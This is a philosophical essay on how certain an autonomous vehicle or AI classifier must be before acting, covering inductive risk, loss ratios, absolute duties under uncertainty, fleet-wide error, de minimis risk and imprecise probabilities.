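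Medical systems show how easily advice becomes a decision. If a program reports an 85% chance of cancer, the doctor and patient can decide whether that justifies surgery. If it instead shows only a warning when the chance is above 90%, the program's makers have already decided that 85% does not deserve one. Myers, writing for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a proposal to tune the threshold to the patient. It might be 90% or higher for someone averse to treatment, and lower for someone who most fears a missed disease. This lets the patient, who will suffer from either error, make the judgement, though they still need time to consider it and some idea of what each error would involve.

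### Value judgements inside a classifier

Jeffrey's division of labour suggests a design in which a program estimates the probabilities and people then supply the values. Philosophers have disputed whether machine learning can separate the two. They usually discuss the problem in terms of "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Karaca, in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, studies binary classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. He argues that the available data alone do not determine which model to build, so modellers have to make social value judgements when they decide how serious each kind of error is. As the Prindle Institute (2021) explains in a discussion of his work, training can weight all errors equally or some more than others, and the modeller chooses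 the weights.

If a program outputs only a class, weighting its errors equally is a value judgement. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) works through the standard calculation. If a missed case is given three times the weight of a false alarm, the program should report a disease whenever its probability is above 1/4. Equal weights put the threshold at 1/2. A modeller who keeps equal weights to avoid making a judgement is therefore still treating a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

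If the program outputs a probability, however, weighting all training images equally may be the right way to keep values out of it. Suppose a blurred image has a 9% chance of showing a person, and a modeller worried about collisions counts every image of a person ten times in training. The program will then learn to output about (10 × 0.09)/(10 × 0.09 + 0.91), or 50%. Someone who takes this for a real probability and applies a cautious threshold counts the harm of a collision twice. It is better to train the program on the actual frequencies and account for how bad each error is afterwards, where other people can see and change those judgements. To this extent Jeffrey's division is possible, and Karaca's argument applies less to a program that reports probabilities than to one that only sorts images into categories.

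But reporting probabilities does not remove every value judgement. With limited data, modellers must decide where a program most needs to be accurate. If they collect many more images of adults than of children, its probabilities may be less accurate for children. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson objects to the assumption that values can enter only through the data and the final decisions, because the design between them also involves value-laden choices. In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) thinks that some arguments inferring the presence of values from the limits of the data are too quick, because the design of learning algorithms also has purely epistemic motivations, those concerned with getting at the truth. Still, he finds that acting on those motivations inevitably brings in other kinds of value judgement.

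Someone must also decide whether the finished model is good enough to use. A company can report a probability for each image, but it either releases the model or does not, so Rudner's argument applies to that decision even if the model only advises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds the same problem in the conclusions researchers draw from tests of models. Its example is a challenge to predict people's life outcomes, where the scores suggested that such outcomes are only weakly predictable. If researchers wrongly accept that conclusion, governments may give up on useful predictions and run less effective policies. If they wrongly reject it, governments may waste money on programs that do not work and harm the people those programs were meant to help.

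Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, oppose Rudner's conclusion about science itself. They defend value-free science on reliabilist grounds, appealing to how reliably a method leads to the truth. If they are right, a scientist may be able to accept a claim about road safety without weighing the social consequences of being wrong. The vehicle would still have to take those consequences into account, because reliability alone does not determine how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one collision.

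### Who chooses L

The main objection to the formula is that it only replaces one hard question with another. How sure the vehicle must be depends on L, which compares an injury or a death with a few seconds of someone's time, and no instrument can measure L. Jeffrey, who used a similar calculation, admitted that numerical utilities are even harder to justify than numerical probabilities, and set the problem aside.

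He did point out that the calculation doesn't need a complete list of values. For a choice between two actions, it needs only the ratio between how much better proceeding is than braking if the way is clear and how much worse it is if a person is there. People can set this ratio by asking how many needless stops it would be reasonable to accept to prevent one collision, without saying what a life is worth in absolute terms. An answer of 1,000 would make L equal to 1,000.

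People will choose different values of L, but they will not always disagree about what to do. If their values range from 50 to 1,000, they all agree that the vehicle should brake when p is below 0.980 and proceed when it is above 0.999, so they would all brake for the blurred object with a 91% chance of being harmless. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same approach to whether a deceased donor's kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers or be routed outside it. Wrongly keeping the kidney in the sequence counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly taking it out as a loss of β, so a program should keep it in if the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The results cover seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, for which the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10. The main results use β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 2/3. Reporting the whole range shows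 where people with different values of β would disagree, but someone still has to choose a value to decide a case with a probability of 0.5.

L may also depend on the threshold it is supposed to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual foundation for expected utility starts from judgements about which options are permissible. If these judgements meet certain consistency conditions, it can be proved that some set of utilities reproduces them. On this account, if someone thinks that the car may proceed above 0.999 but not below it, her L is 999 because of that judgement, so she cannot use L to justify the threshold. The question about needless stops avoids this circularity, but only if judgements about outcomes that are sure to happen can settle what to do about risky ones, which Hansson denies.

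Even if the reasoning is circular, the formula can still reveal inconsistencies and extend a judgement to new cases. If the same person thinks that an ambulance's time is worth ten times as much as an ordinary car's, she should accept a threshold of 999/(999 + 10), or about 0.990, for the ambulance. If she finds this too low, she has to revise one of her judgements.

A manufacturer that refuses to choose L still builds an assumption about it into its vehicles. If they proceed at 0.99, they act as if a collision were no worse than 99 needless stops, whatever the engineers had in mind. Rudner thought that scientists who make such judgements unconsciously leave an essential part of their method "scientifically out of control", and that objectivity requires them to be precise about the judgements they make. The same advice suits engineers, because other people can object to L if it is published.

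A published value can still be the wrong one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls a decision "epistemically correct" if it keeps to the level of inductive risk that the decision-makers have chosen, and says that choosing the level is an ethical decision. One of its examples is a system that accuses students of cheating. Suppose a university accuses students whenever the probability that they cheated is at least 0.8. Of the students at exactly that probability, one in five is innocent, and accusing them is epistemically correct in this sense. But the threshold implies that a false accusation is only four times as bad as letting a cheat go, and a student could reasonably reject that figure without disputing the system's probabilities.

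Who should set the threshold depends partly on who is harmed by the errors. A patient can set her own because both a missed disease and a needless operation would happen to her. On the road, the passenger saves time at the pedestrian's risk, so neither can fairly choose for both, and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to prefer a low L. This is a good case for having a public authority decide, like Bernoulli's magistrates, though it should fix L rather than p. A public table of losses for different speeds and injuries would give manufacturers a firm standard while allowing the required certainty to rise with the danger. The authority would have to say openly how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one death, and some people will object that no number is high enough, because the duty not to kill can't be traded against delays.

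## Duties that must not be broken, and decisions repeated many times

People who refuse to weigh a death against any number of delays often believe that some duties are absolute, meaning that no amount of good can justify breaking them. Kant thought this about keeping promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe about never knowingly punishing the innocent. For the vehicle, the obvious candidate is a duty never to kill an innocent person. If the vehicle knows that a person is lying on the road, it must not drive over them, however many passengers this delays. But the vehicle has only a probability that someone is there, and it is hard to say what an absolute duty requires when an action might break it.

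### Why an absolute duty needs a threshold

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to extend an absolute duty to uncertain cases. One is to forbid every act that has any chance of breaking the duty, which would forbid almost everything. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, and whatever you do today might break a promise you have forgotten. The vehicle could not drive past the unclear object, and it could not brake, because a motorcyclist behind might run into it and die. An infinite loss in the formula from the last section has much the same effect. As L grows, L/(L + 1) approaches 1, so the vehicle could never be sure enough to proceed.

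Another way is to apply the duty only when the act is certain to break it. An act with a 99.9% chance of killing someone would then be acceptable if its benefits were large enough. Since almost nothing is certain, the duty would almost never apply.

That leaves a threshold somewhere in between. Lundgren quotes the usual rule from *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019): "it is permissible to Φ only if" the probability that Φing will breach the constraint "is lower than some threshold". Φ is any act, and the constraint is the duty. If the threshold is 0.01, the vehicle may proceed only when it is more than 99% certain that it will not kill anyone, and even then there may be other reasons to brake.

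Unlike the threshold L/(L + G), this one does not fall as the gain from proceeding rises. Suppose an ambulance is carrying a dying patient and the estimated probability that the way is clear is 0.98. Hitting someone is a loss (L) of 1,000, and arriving in time is a gain (G) of 500. L/(L + G) is then 1,000/1,500, or about 0.67, so the ambulance should go on. An absolutist who requires the risk of hitting someone to be below 0.01 must tell it to stop, because the risk is 0.02, and would have to do so even if it carried a hundred patients. Once the risk is below 0.01, the absolutist can weigh losses against gains.

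The figure of 0.01 is also hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that any such figure is arbitrary, since nothing in the duty explains why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. The law also has to draw arbitrary lines, such as the voting age, but nobody thinks that a person's judgement changes on her eighteenth birthday. An absolutist does think that something changes at the threshold, because benefits count only on one side of it.

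Limiting the duty to intentional killing to avoid probabilities would leave people on the road unprotected. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. A vehicle that drives over an unclear object is not aiming at anybody, so the duty would not stop it even if the object was 50% likely to be a person. Huemer adds that the doctrine doesn't remove the uncertainty even where harm is intended. If it is permissible to attack a soldier but not a civilian, someone who shoots on purpose still has to decide how sure he must be that the target is a soldier.

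### Two skiers and one bullet

The best-known objection to thresholds comes from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to save a group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. Suppose it is permissible to kill someone who is deliberately trying to murder others, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who endangers them by accident. You have a rifle, but you don't know whether the skiers are endangering people deliberately or by accident.

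Say that you must be at least 99% sure that a skier is guilty before you shoot, and that you are 99.2% sure about each of them. If their guilt is independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the other, the probability that both are guilty is

0.992 × 0.992 ≈ 0.984

Each shot passes the test on its own, but shooting both skiers fails it, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 1.6%. So each shot is permissible, even though the act made up of exactly those two shots is not.

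The absolutist could answer that we should judge each shot separately and ignore the pair. A variant of Jackson and Smith's case counters this answer. Suppose you have only one bullet but can kill both skiers with it. That single shot has a 1.6% chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it. But if we judge each shot separately, the threshold permits killing the same two people with two bullets, on the same evidence and to save the same twenty lives, and the number of bullets can't matter that much.

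It also does not help much to say that the first shot uses up part of an allowance, making the second wrong. Huemer accepts that two acts can each be permissible on their own even though doing both is wrong. A bomb disposal officer might make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. In that case, though, cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other, whereas shooting one skier does not affect the people below the other skier or the evidence about him.

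His main objection to an allowance concerns long series of acts. If the threshold is 0.01, courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of it, or 1 in 100,000, would be far more cautious than any real court. Yet if they made a million convictions, all close to that limit, about ten of the people convicted would be innocent, and the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would be over 99.99%. Limiting that chance to 1% for the whole series would therefore rule out criminal justice in any large country.

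### Counting by person, or putting a ceiling on benefits

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by applying it to each person at risk separately. They argue that duties of this kind are grounded in the status of individual persons, which a sum of persons lacks. On their view, you should therefore consider separately how likely you are to wrong each skier. That probability is 0.8% for each, so you may shoot both, whether with two bullets or one.

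This handles the skiers well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the original problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Two independent risks of 0.8% to one skier again add up to about 1.6%. Huemer concedes that this may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer, but for vehicles they are ordinary. Suppose a woman crosses the same street twice a day for 50 years, and each time a vehicle exposes her to a 1 in a million chance of death. After 36,500 crossings, her total risk is about 3.6%, well above a limit of 1% per person, although no single vehicle came near that limit.

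The other difficulty is that the view sets no limit on the number of victims. In Huemer's example, the threshold is 10% and a soldier in a just war can end it at once in either of two ways, each saving many times more lives than it takes. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he could destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and kill a million civilians. No inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk above 10%, so on this view he may destroy the city but may not shoot the man. A defender could add a limit on total harm, but that would require adding up harm across people, which the view was meant to avoid.

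Lazar and Lee-Stronach instead defend absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory, which critics had thought incompatible with it. They cap the value of all the good an act can do, and treat breaking the duty as bad enough to outweigh that maximum. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, but a risk of less than 10% can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake, because 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The threshold follows from the two values and needs no separate stipulation, though someone still has to choose those values.

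In the skiers example, suppose the first ten lives saved are worth 50, the next ten 25, the next ten 12.5, and so on, so the total never reaches 100.

| Chance that each skier is innocent | Shoot one | Shoot both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 50 − 8 = 42 | 75 − 16 = 59 |
| 4% | 50 − 40 = 10 | 75 − 80 = −5 |

At 0.8% you should shoot both. At 4% you should shoot only one, whether you have one bullet or two. This avoids the paradox, but only by counting the second group of ten half as much as the first, and the people in that group could fairly ask why. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, objects to this feature with an example about headaches. If the first headache counts as a loss of 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on, no number of headaches will be as bad as a death worth −2. But we must then prefer relieving the first person's headache to relieving the tenth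 person's equally painful one.

The ceiling is a particular problem for a machine that acts many times. If a fleet of vehicles has already saved a hundred lives by driving better than people do, saving ten more adds only about 0.05 on the scale above. The designers can avoid this by restarting the count for each decision, but then they must define what counts as one decision, as in the single bullet case.

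Huemer's own solution is to replace absolute duties with duties of large but finite weight. If certainly breaking a duty has weight W, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. The duty not to kill can still outweigh nearly everything. Two small risks count for as much as one risk twice the size (as long as the chance of both going wrong is negligible, or each death counts separately). Absolutists will object that this would allow a vehicle to kill somebody deliberately if that saved enough passengers from being late. This is a real drawback, but an absolutist who adopts a threshold already allows passengers' time to justify a risk of killing, and over enough journeys those risks will lead to deaths.

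Programmers who want a machine to follow principles have to make this choice explicitly. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that serves three patients. It hears their requests but isn't told whether a patient wants water or needs resuscitation, so it has to estimate the probability of each. The robot ranks its principles and gives each a weight. If the weights are finite, several lower-ranking principles can together outweigh a higher one. If a principle has infinite weight, even a tiny chance that it applies is enough to decide what the robot does. A robot with an infinitely weighty duty to resuscitate would therefore answer every call, since any call might be an emergency, and would never recharge while a call was waiting. Eventually its battery would run out, and it could not resuscitate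 anyone.

### A million decisions from one program

Suppose a vehicle drives past unclear objects whenever it is at least 99% sure that nobody is there, and that it is exactly 99% sure each time. If the cases are independent, the probability that it makes no error in 100 decisions is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the probability of at least one error is about 0.63. In a million decisions, we should expect about 10,000 errors.

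| Probability that each decision is correct | Chance of an error in 100 decisions | Expected errors in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.095 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

To be 99% sure of making no error in 100 decisions, the vehicle would have to be about 99.99% sure each time. For a million decisions, the chance of error in each would have to be about 1 in 100 million. On most decisions, real vehicles do much better than the first row suggests, because most roads are obviously clear. The table shows what happens if they often act at the limit of what the rule allows.

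Errors are unlikely to be independent when all the vehicles run the same program. One driver's failure to notice a person in dark clothes is little evidence that the next driver will fail too, but if a program fails to recognise someone on a low sledge, every copy will probably fail in the same way. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that none of the million decisions is wrong and a 1% chance of a disaster in which all of them are. The expected number of errors is still 10,000. The errors may also repeatedly affect the same group of people, whose risk is then much higher than average.

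On the cost-based view, it makes no difference whether the acceptable level of risk is set for the single decision, the vehicle or the fleet, as long as we can simply add up gains and losses. A series of decisions is then worth making if each decision in it is. For example, with L at 99 and each decision exactly at the threshold of 0.99, a million decisions to proceed yield an expected 990,000 gains of 1 and 10,000 losses of 99, which cancel out, as they do for a single decision.

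With an absolute duty, it matters a great deal whether the risk threshold applies to each decision or to the whole approach. If it applies to each decision, the result depends on how engineers divide up the vehicle's behaviour. A vehicle that takes five seconds to pass an object and reconsiders ten times a second makes 50 decisions. If each decision adds an independent 0.04% chance of hitting someone, each is well below a 1% limit, but the chance of a collision on the whole approach is about 2%. A slower computer that made only one decision for the same approach would have to stop, because the full 2% risk would count against that decision.

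If the threshold applies to each vehicle over its lifetime, old vehicles will need more certainty than new ones. In Huemer's parallel example, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might have to demand 99% certainty at the next trial, while the juror beside her needs only 95%. Similarly, two identical vehicles could approach the same pedestrian with the same evidence, and only the one that had driven fewer kilometres would be allowed to go on, even though the pedestrian has no reason to care about the vehicle's history.

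A limit on the whole fleet avoids this, but it makes the required certainty depend on how many vehicles a company sells. Splitting the company in two would give each half its own limit without making anybody safer. No large fleet could meet a limit of a 1% chance of ever killing an innocent person, and neither could all the drivers of a large city counted together.

An absolutist might assess each decision separately, despite the problem of dividing decisions up. That is at least natural for a human driver, who decides about each journey when she makes it. But the maker of a fleet, like the marksman with one bullet, performs a single act. It releases one program to a million vehicles, and that release will almost certainly kill someone. The maker can't defend the release by pointing out that each later decision carries a small risk, because it is responsible for the rule that produces all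 of them. So an absolute duty not to kill, with a threshold on the total risk, would seem to forbid releasing the program even if it would kill far fewer people than human drivers do.

Aboodi and colleagues would allow the release if no individual faced too high a risk. Something like this seems to be part of the answer, provided we add up each person's risk over time and across all the vehicles she meets. The woman who crosses the street twice a day has a complaint about her total risk of 3.6%, and she would have the same complaint if ten companies had each contributed a tenth of it.

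A limit on the risk to each person still leaves open whether the total number of deaths matters. Suppose a fleet exposes each of a million residents to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every year, in return for slightly quicker journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how such cases divide contractualists, who think that moral rules are correct if no one could reasonably reject them. Those who judge a rule in advance (ex ante) can point out that people accept such odds for themselves, for example by cycling to the shop rather than walking. Those who judge it by what finally happens to each person (ex post) have to justify it to the ten or so residents who die each year, which is hard when the benefit to others is only a slightly quicker journey.

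The ex ante view has an advantage before the release, because nobody knows who the ten will be. But the maker can know who they are likely to be. If most of them will be wheelchair users because the program recognises wheelchair users badly, then wheelchair users face a higher risk than 1 in 100,000, and quoting them that figure would be misleading. A regulator should therefore consider both the expected number of deaths across the fleet and the yearly risk to the people most exposed. The threshold for a single decision should keep both acceptable, and it may have to change as the number of vehicles on the road grows.

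### Risks too small to count

Absolutists face the problem that every act carries some small risk, but perhaps we may ignore risks that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that absolutist theories can then give usable guidance about risky acts. Risk managers have a similar idea, the de minimis principle, named after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, lists examples from American regulation, including a cutoff of 1 in a million for lifetime cancer risk and rules that consider only floods expected at least once in a hundred years. He thinks fully rational policymakers would have no use for such cutoffs. People with limited time and attention might benefit from some of them, but it is not clear which.

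Smith thinks ignoring small risks can be rational even when it saves no effort. If a death is infinitely bad, then any probability of death above zero is an infinite expected loss, so the small risk of a fatal crash would rule out driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Very large finite losses can cause a similar problem. For example, a stranger might threaten to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. If the war would kill several billion people, even a 1 in a billion chance that he can start it is an expected loss of several lives, which is worse than losing a wallet. Smith thinks you may ignore that chance and keep your wallet.

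The simplest way to build this into a calculation is to drop every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then work out the expected utility as usual.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject all such cutoffs as part of a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that the principle will either recommend ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or be unusable by ordinary agents with limited information. They later wrote that one has to apply the principle either locally or globally, and that both cause problems. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in a million, and a fleet passes a certain kind of crossing 20 million times a year, each time with a 1 in 2 million risk of killing someone. If we apply the cutoff locally, to each crossing, we ignore the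 risk every time, and about ten people die each year. If we apply it globally, to the total, we can't ignore the risk, but we have to add up all the small risks that the cutoff was supposed to let us ignore to find this out.

Smith gives an example of this happening within a single decision. One house in 10,000 in his area has asbestos in the walls, half of it blue and half brown, and both kinds are equally dangerous. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, he must consider the chance of releasing asbestos when he drills into a wall. But if he lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and he may ignore both. A vehicle's software could easily make this mistake. If it sorts people into adults, children, cyclists and wheelchair users, the chance of each may fall below the cutoff even though the chance of "a person" would not. With fine enough categories, every outcome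 would fall below the cutoff, including an empty road, and the software would have no outcomes left to use in its calculation.

Terje Aven and Seif responded by defending the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) clarify their original argument in their reply, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. A knowledge threshold would let us ignore a small probability only if we know enough to rely on it. This is appealing because it would stop a manufacturer from dismissing a danger because of a few test drives. But it would not help with the crossings or the asbestos, where the frequencies are known and the problem comes from adding them up.

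Smith agrees that a cutoff based on probability fails, and proposes one based on abnormality. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something, such as a breakdown or a diversion, must explain the delay. If your opponent at poker is dealt a better hand than your three of a kind, you are unlucky, but the outcome needs no special explanation. On his view, we may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, while probabilities still determine how much the others count.

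This fits a judgement that many people share. Smith would drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, although he might kill someone on the way. He would not get them by firing a revolver at an innocent person, even if he picked it from a huge number of revolvers, only one of which was loaded, and was less likely to kill anyone than by driving. A death on the drive would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, whereas the loaded chamber is as normal a result as any other. The view also deals with the two kinds of asbestos. "Blue or brown" is only as abnormal as the more normal of the two, so how finely the outcomes are divided no longer matters.

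Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. The first applies to any de minimis rule. Suppose two options have the same value in every normal situation, but one is worse in some very abnormal situation. Anyone who ignores that situation will be indifferent between them, although one option is never worse and sometimes better. Smith suggests using ordinary expected utility to break such ties. This works only for exact ties. If the worse option is also a penny cheaper, the rule would allow a manufacturer to accept a small risk of death to save the penny.

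They also object that we should not ignore diseases such as Addison's disease just because they are abnormal, when treatment is cheap and effective. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but might have to consider it after a tick bite, because the disease would then need less explanation. The remaining objection is that some of the worst outcomes, such as extreme levels of radon gas in a building, are also among the most abnormal. Smith replies that knowing the average level of radon does not make a high level abnormal in his sense, though a thorough test that found none would. He accepts that we may sometimes ignore extreme dangers. Driving to the shops past diplomatic buildings slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy and so causing a nuclear war, but he does not think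 this should decide where anyone buys groceries.

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* rejects this account of risk for any theory of how people ought to make decisions, and the fleet example suggests one reason to doubt it. The account handles the vehicle's ordinary errors well. If 1 in 10,000 blurred images shows a person, a person in the next image needs no more explanation than a losing hand at poker, so the vehicle must not ignore the possibility, however small it is. But if a vehicle's brakes failed just after passing inspection, the failure would need an explanation, so the account allows the vehicle to ignore that risk. The account also treats at least one brake failure among a million inspected vehicles as only as abnormal as the most normal of the individual failures. It therefore allows the manufacturer to ignore the risk across the whole fleet, even though we should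 expect ten failures if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

Smith could say that the manufacturer's records of past failures change its evidence. But the designers could give each vehicle the same records, and then the vehicle could not ignore the risk either. Smith could also point out that his theory permits people to ignore abnormal risks but never requires it. Even that permission is too generous for a company deciding how many brakes to test.

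A vehicle has little time to calculate, so its designer may need to leave some outcomes out, and can choose them by how little they contribute to the result. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10 million and a loss of 1,000 lowers the value of proceeding by only 0.0001, compared with a gain of 1. Leaving it out won't change the vehicle's decision, as long as the designer has checked beforehand that the omitted outcomes are too small to matter when added together. A thousand outcomes like this one would lower the value by 0.1. A designer who wants the vehicle to ignore Smith's envoy when choosing a route needs some other justification, because a nuclear war is so bad that its contribution might be large even at a tiny probability.

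## Whether 0.99 to 1 is better than 0.8 to 1

Most of the calculations so far gave the vehicle a single probability that the way is clear, but its makers can often justify only a range. Lundgren leaves open how much it matters ethically whether that range is 0.99 to 1 or 0.8 to 1. For the unclear object on the road, both ranges include certainty that the way is clear, but the chance that a person is there could be as high as 1 in 5 with the wider range and only 1 in 100 with the narrower one.

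### What an interval adds to a single number

A single probability can fail to show how much evidence it is based on. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses. Anyone who knows this should be very close to 83% confident of heads on the next toss. In a second example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You have no statistics on whether the next object will be toothpaste, and 54% confidence seems no better than 18% or 91%. Many philosophers think the right response is a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga disagrees, for reasons given below.

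The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a state of belief to a committee. Each member holds one exact probability that the evidence allows, and the committee asserts only what all its members accept. If the vehicle's interval is 0.8 to 1, the committee agrees that the way is more likely to be clear than not, but not that the probability is at least 0.9.

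An interval also doesn't show which of the values inside it are more plausible. If the designers had good reason to think 0.8, 0.9 and 1 equally plausible, and no other value possible, they could use the average, 0.9, as an ordinary probability. For a single decision, that average is all they would need to know about the probability to calculate expected utility. Intervals are for cases where nobody has a good basis for weighting the values.

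### When precision changes the decision

The vehicle should proceed if the probability that the way is clear exceeds the earlier threshold, L/(L + 1). The table gives the expected utility of proceeding at the lower and upper ends of each interval. Braking always has a utility of 0.

| Loss L | Threshold | Proceeding, with 0.8 to 1 | Proceeding, with 0.99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |
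| 50 | about 0.980 | −9.2 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.999 | −199.2 to 1 | −9.01 to 1 |

At a loss of 3, every probability in either interval is above the threshold, so a delivery robot should go on in both cases and the extra precision makes no difference. At 50, the narrow interval is entirely above the threshold but the wide one contains values on both sides of it, so the vehicle needs the extra precision to determine what it should do. At 1,000, the threshold falls inside both intervals, so even 0.99 to 1 is too imprecise to settle the decision by expected utility alone.

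The lower ends of the intervals, 0.8 and 0.99, are the thresholds for losses of 4 and 99. Between those losses, the narrow interval settles the decision and the wide one does not. Below 4 the wide interval is good enough, and above 99 the vehicle needs something better than either. The answer to Lundgren's question therefore depends on the kind of decision, and it is definite once someone has chosen L.

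However, better evidence can also favour braking. A manufacturer that starts with 0.8 to 1 and collects more data might end up with 0.85 to 0.9 instead of 0.99 to 1. At a loss of 50, that would also settle the decision, because every value in the new interval is below 0.980 and the vehicle should brake. Greater precision lets the vehicle act on actual road conditions, whether that means fewer needless stops or fewer collisions.

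### Three rules for undecided cases

The vehicle still has to act when its interval contains the threshold. Suppose the loss is 50 and the interval is 0.8 to 1.

A worst-case rule calculates each option's expected utility using the probability in the interval that makes it lowest, then picks the option with the highest result. With the interval 0.8 to 1, the probability used for proceeding is 0.8, and the expected utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2. Braking has a utility of 0 whatever the probability, so the vehicle should brake. With the interval 0.99 to 1, the lowest expected utility of proceeding is 0.49, so the vehicle should proceed. Minimax is more cautious and would stop the vehicle for every leaf, because it considers only the worst outcome, however improbable.

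A permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected utility at at least one probability in the interval. At a probability of 1, proceeding is worth 1 and beats braking, but at 0.8 braking is better, so the vehicle may do either.

The midpoint rule replaces the interval 0.8 to 1 with its midpoint, 0.9. Proceeding is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so the vehicle should brake.

Here the worst-case and midpoint rules agree, but they disagree when the loss is between 4 and 9. At a loss of 6, proceeding is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 at the midpoint and 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 in the worst case. Choosing between the rules partly decides who bears the consequences of what the manufacturer does not know. Passengers lose time if the worst-case rule stops the vehicle when the way was nearly always clear, while pedestrians get hurt if the midpoint rule lets it go when the true frequency was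 0.8. It seems unfair to put this burden on pedestrians, since the passengers gain from proceeding and the manufacturer could have collected more data. The midpoint rule also treats 0.8 to 1 exactly like 0.89 to 0.91, so under that rule reporting an interval has no more effect than reporting 0.9 alone.

The permissive rule gives manufacturers an incentive to test less. Suppose that careful tests narrow the interval to between 0.8 and 0.95. At a loss of 50, every value in it is below the threshold, so the vehicle must brake. A competitor that tests less and can say only "0.8 to 1" may let its vehicles drive on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general worry about permissive rules, which concerns the distant effects of our actions. If we know so little about these effects that, for almost any action, some admissible probability favours it, a permissive rule may permit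 almost anything.

The worst-case rule has the opposite effect, since more ignorance usually means more stopping, but it works this well only because braking is safe in the example. Suppose that a lorry is following, that a rear collision would also be a loss of 50, and that braking would cause one with a probability between 0 and 0.3. In the worst case, braking is worth −15, which is lower than the −9.2 for driving on, so the vehicle should drive on towards an object that may be a person. If tests had shown that the probability of a rear collision was at most 0.1, the worst case for braking would be −5 and the vehicle should stop. The rule can therefore shift danger onto pedestrians merely because the engineers studied lorries less thoroughly.

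### Is it reasonable to be wary of unknown odds?

Someone who rejects intervals will say that the vehicle's makers should settle on their best single estimate and maximise expected utility. On this view, an estimate of 0.9 should lead to the same act whether it comes from a million observations or from a guess. The best-known evidence that people do not reason this way comes from examples Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

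The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for blue or yellow.

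No assignment of single probabilities can justify both preferences. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours, and suppose all the prizes are the same. Preferring red to blue requires r > b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. But someone who uses intervals and the worst-case rule can have both preferences. The probability of blue lies between 0 and 2/3, so a bet on blue has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, compared with 1/3 for red. "Red or yellow" has a worst-case chance of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "blue or yellow".

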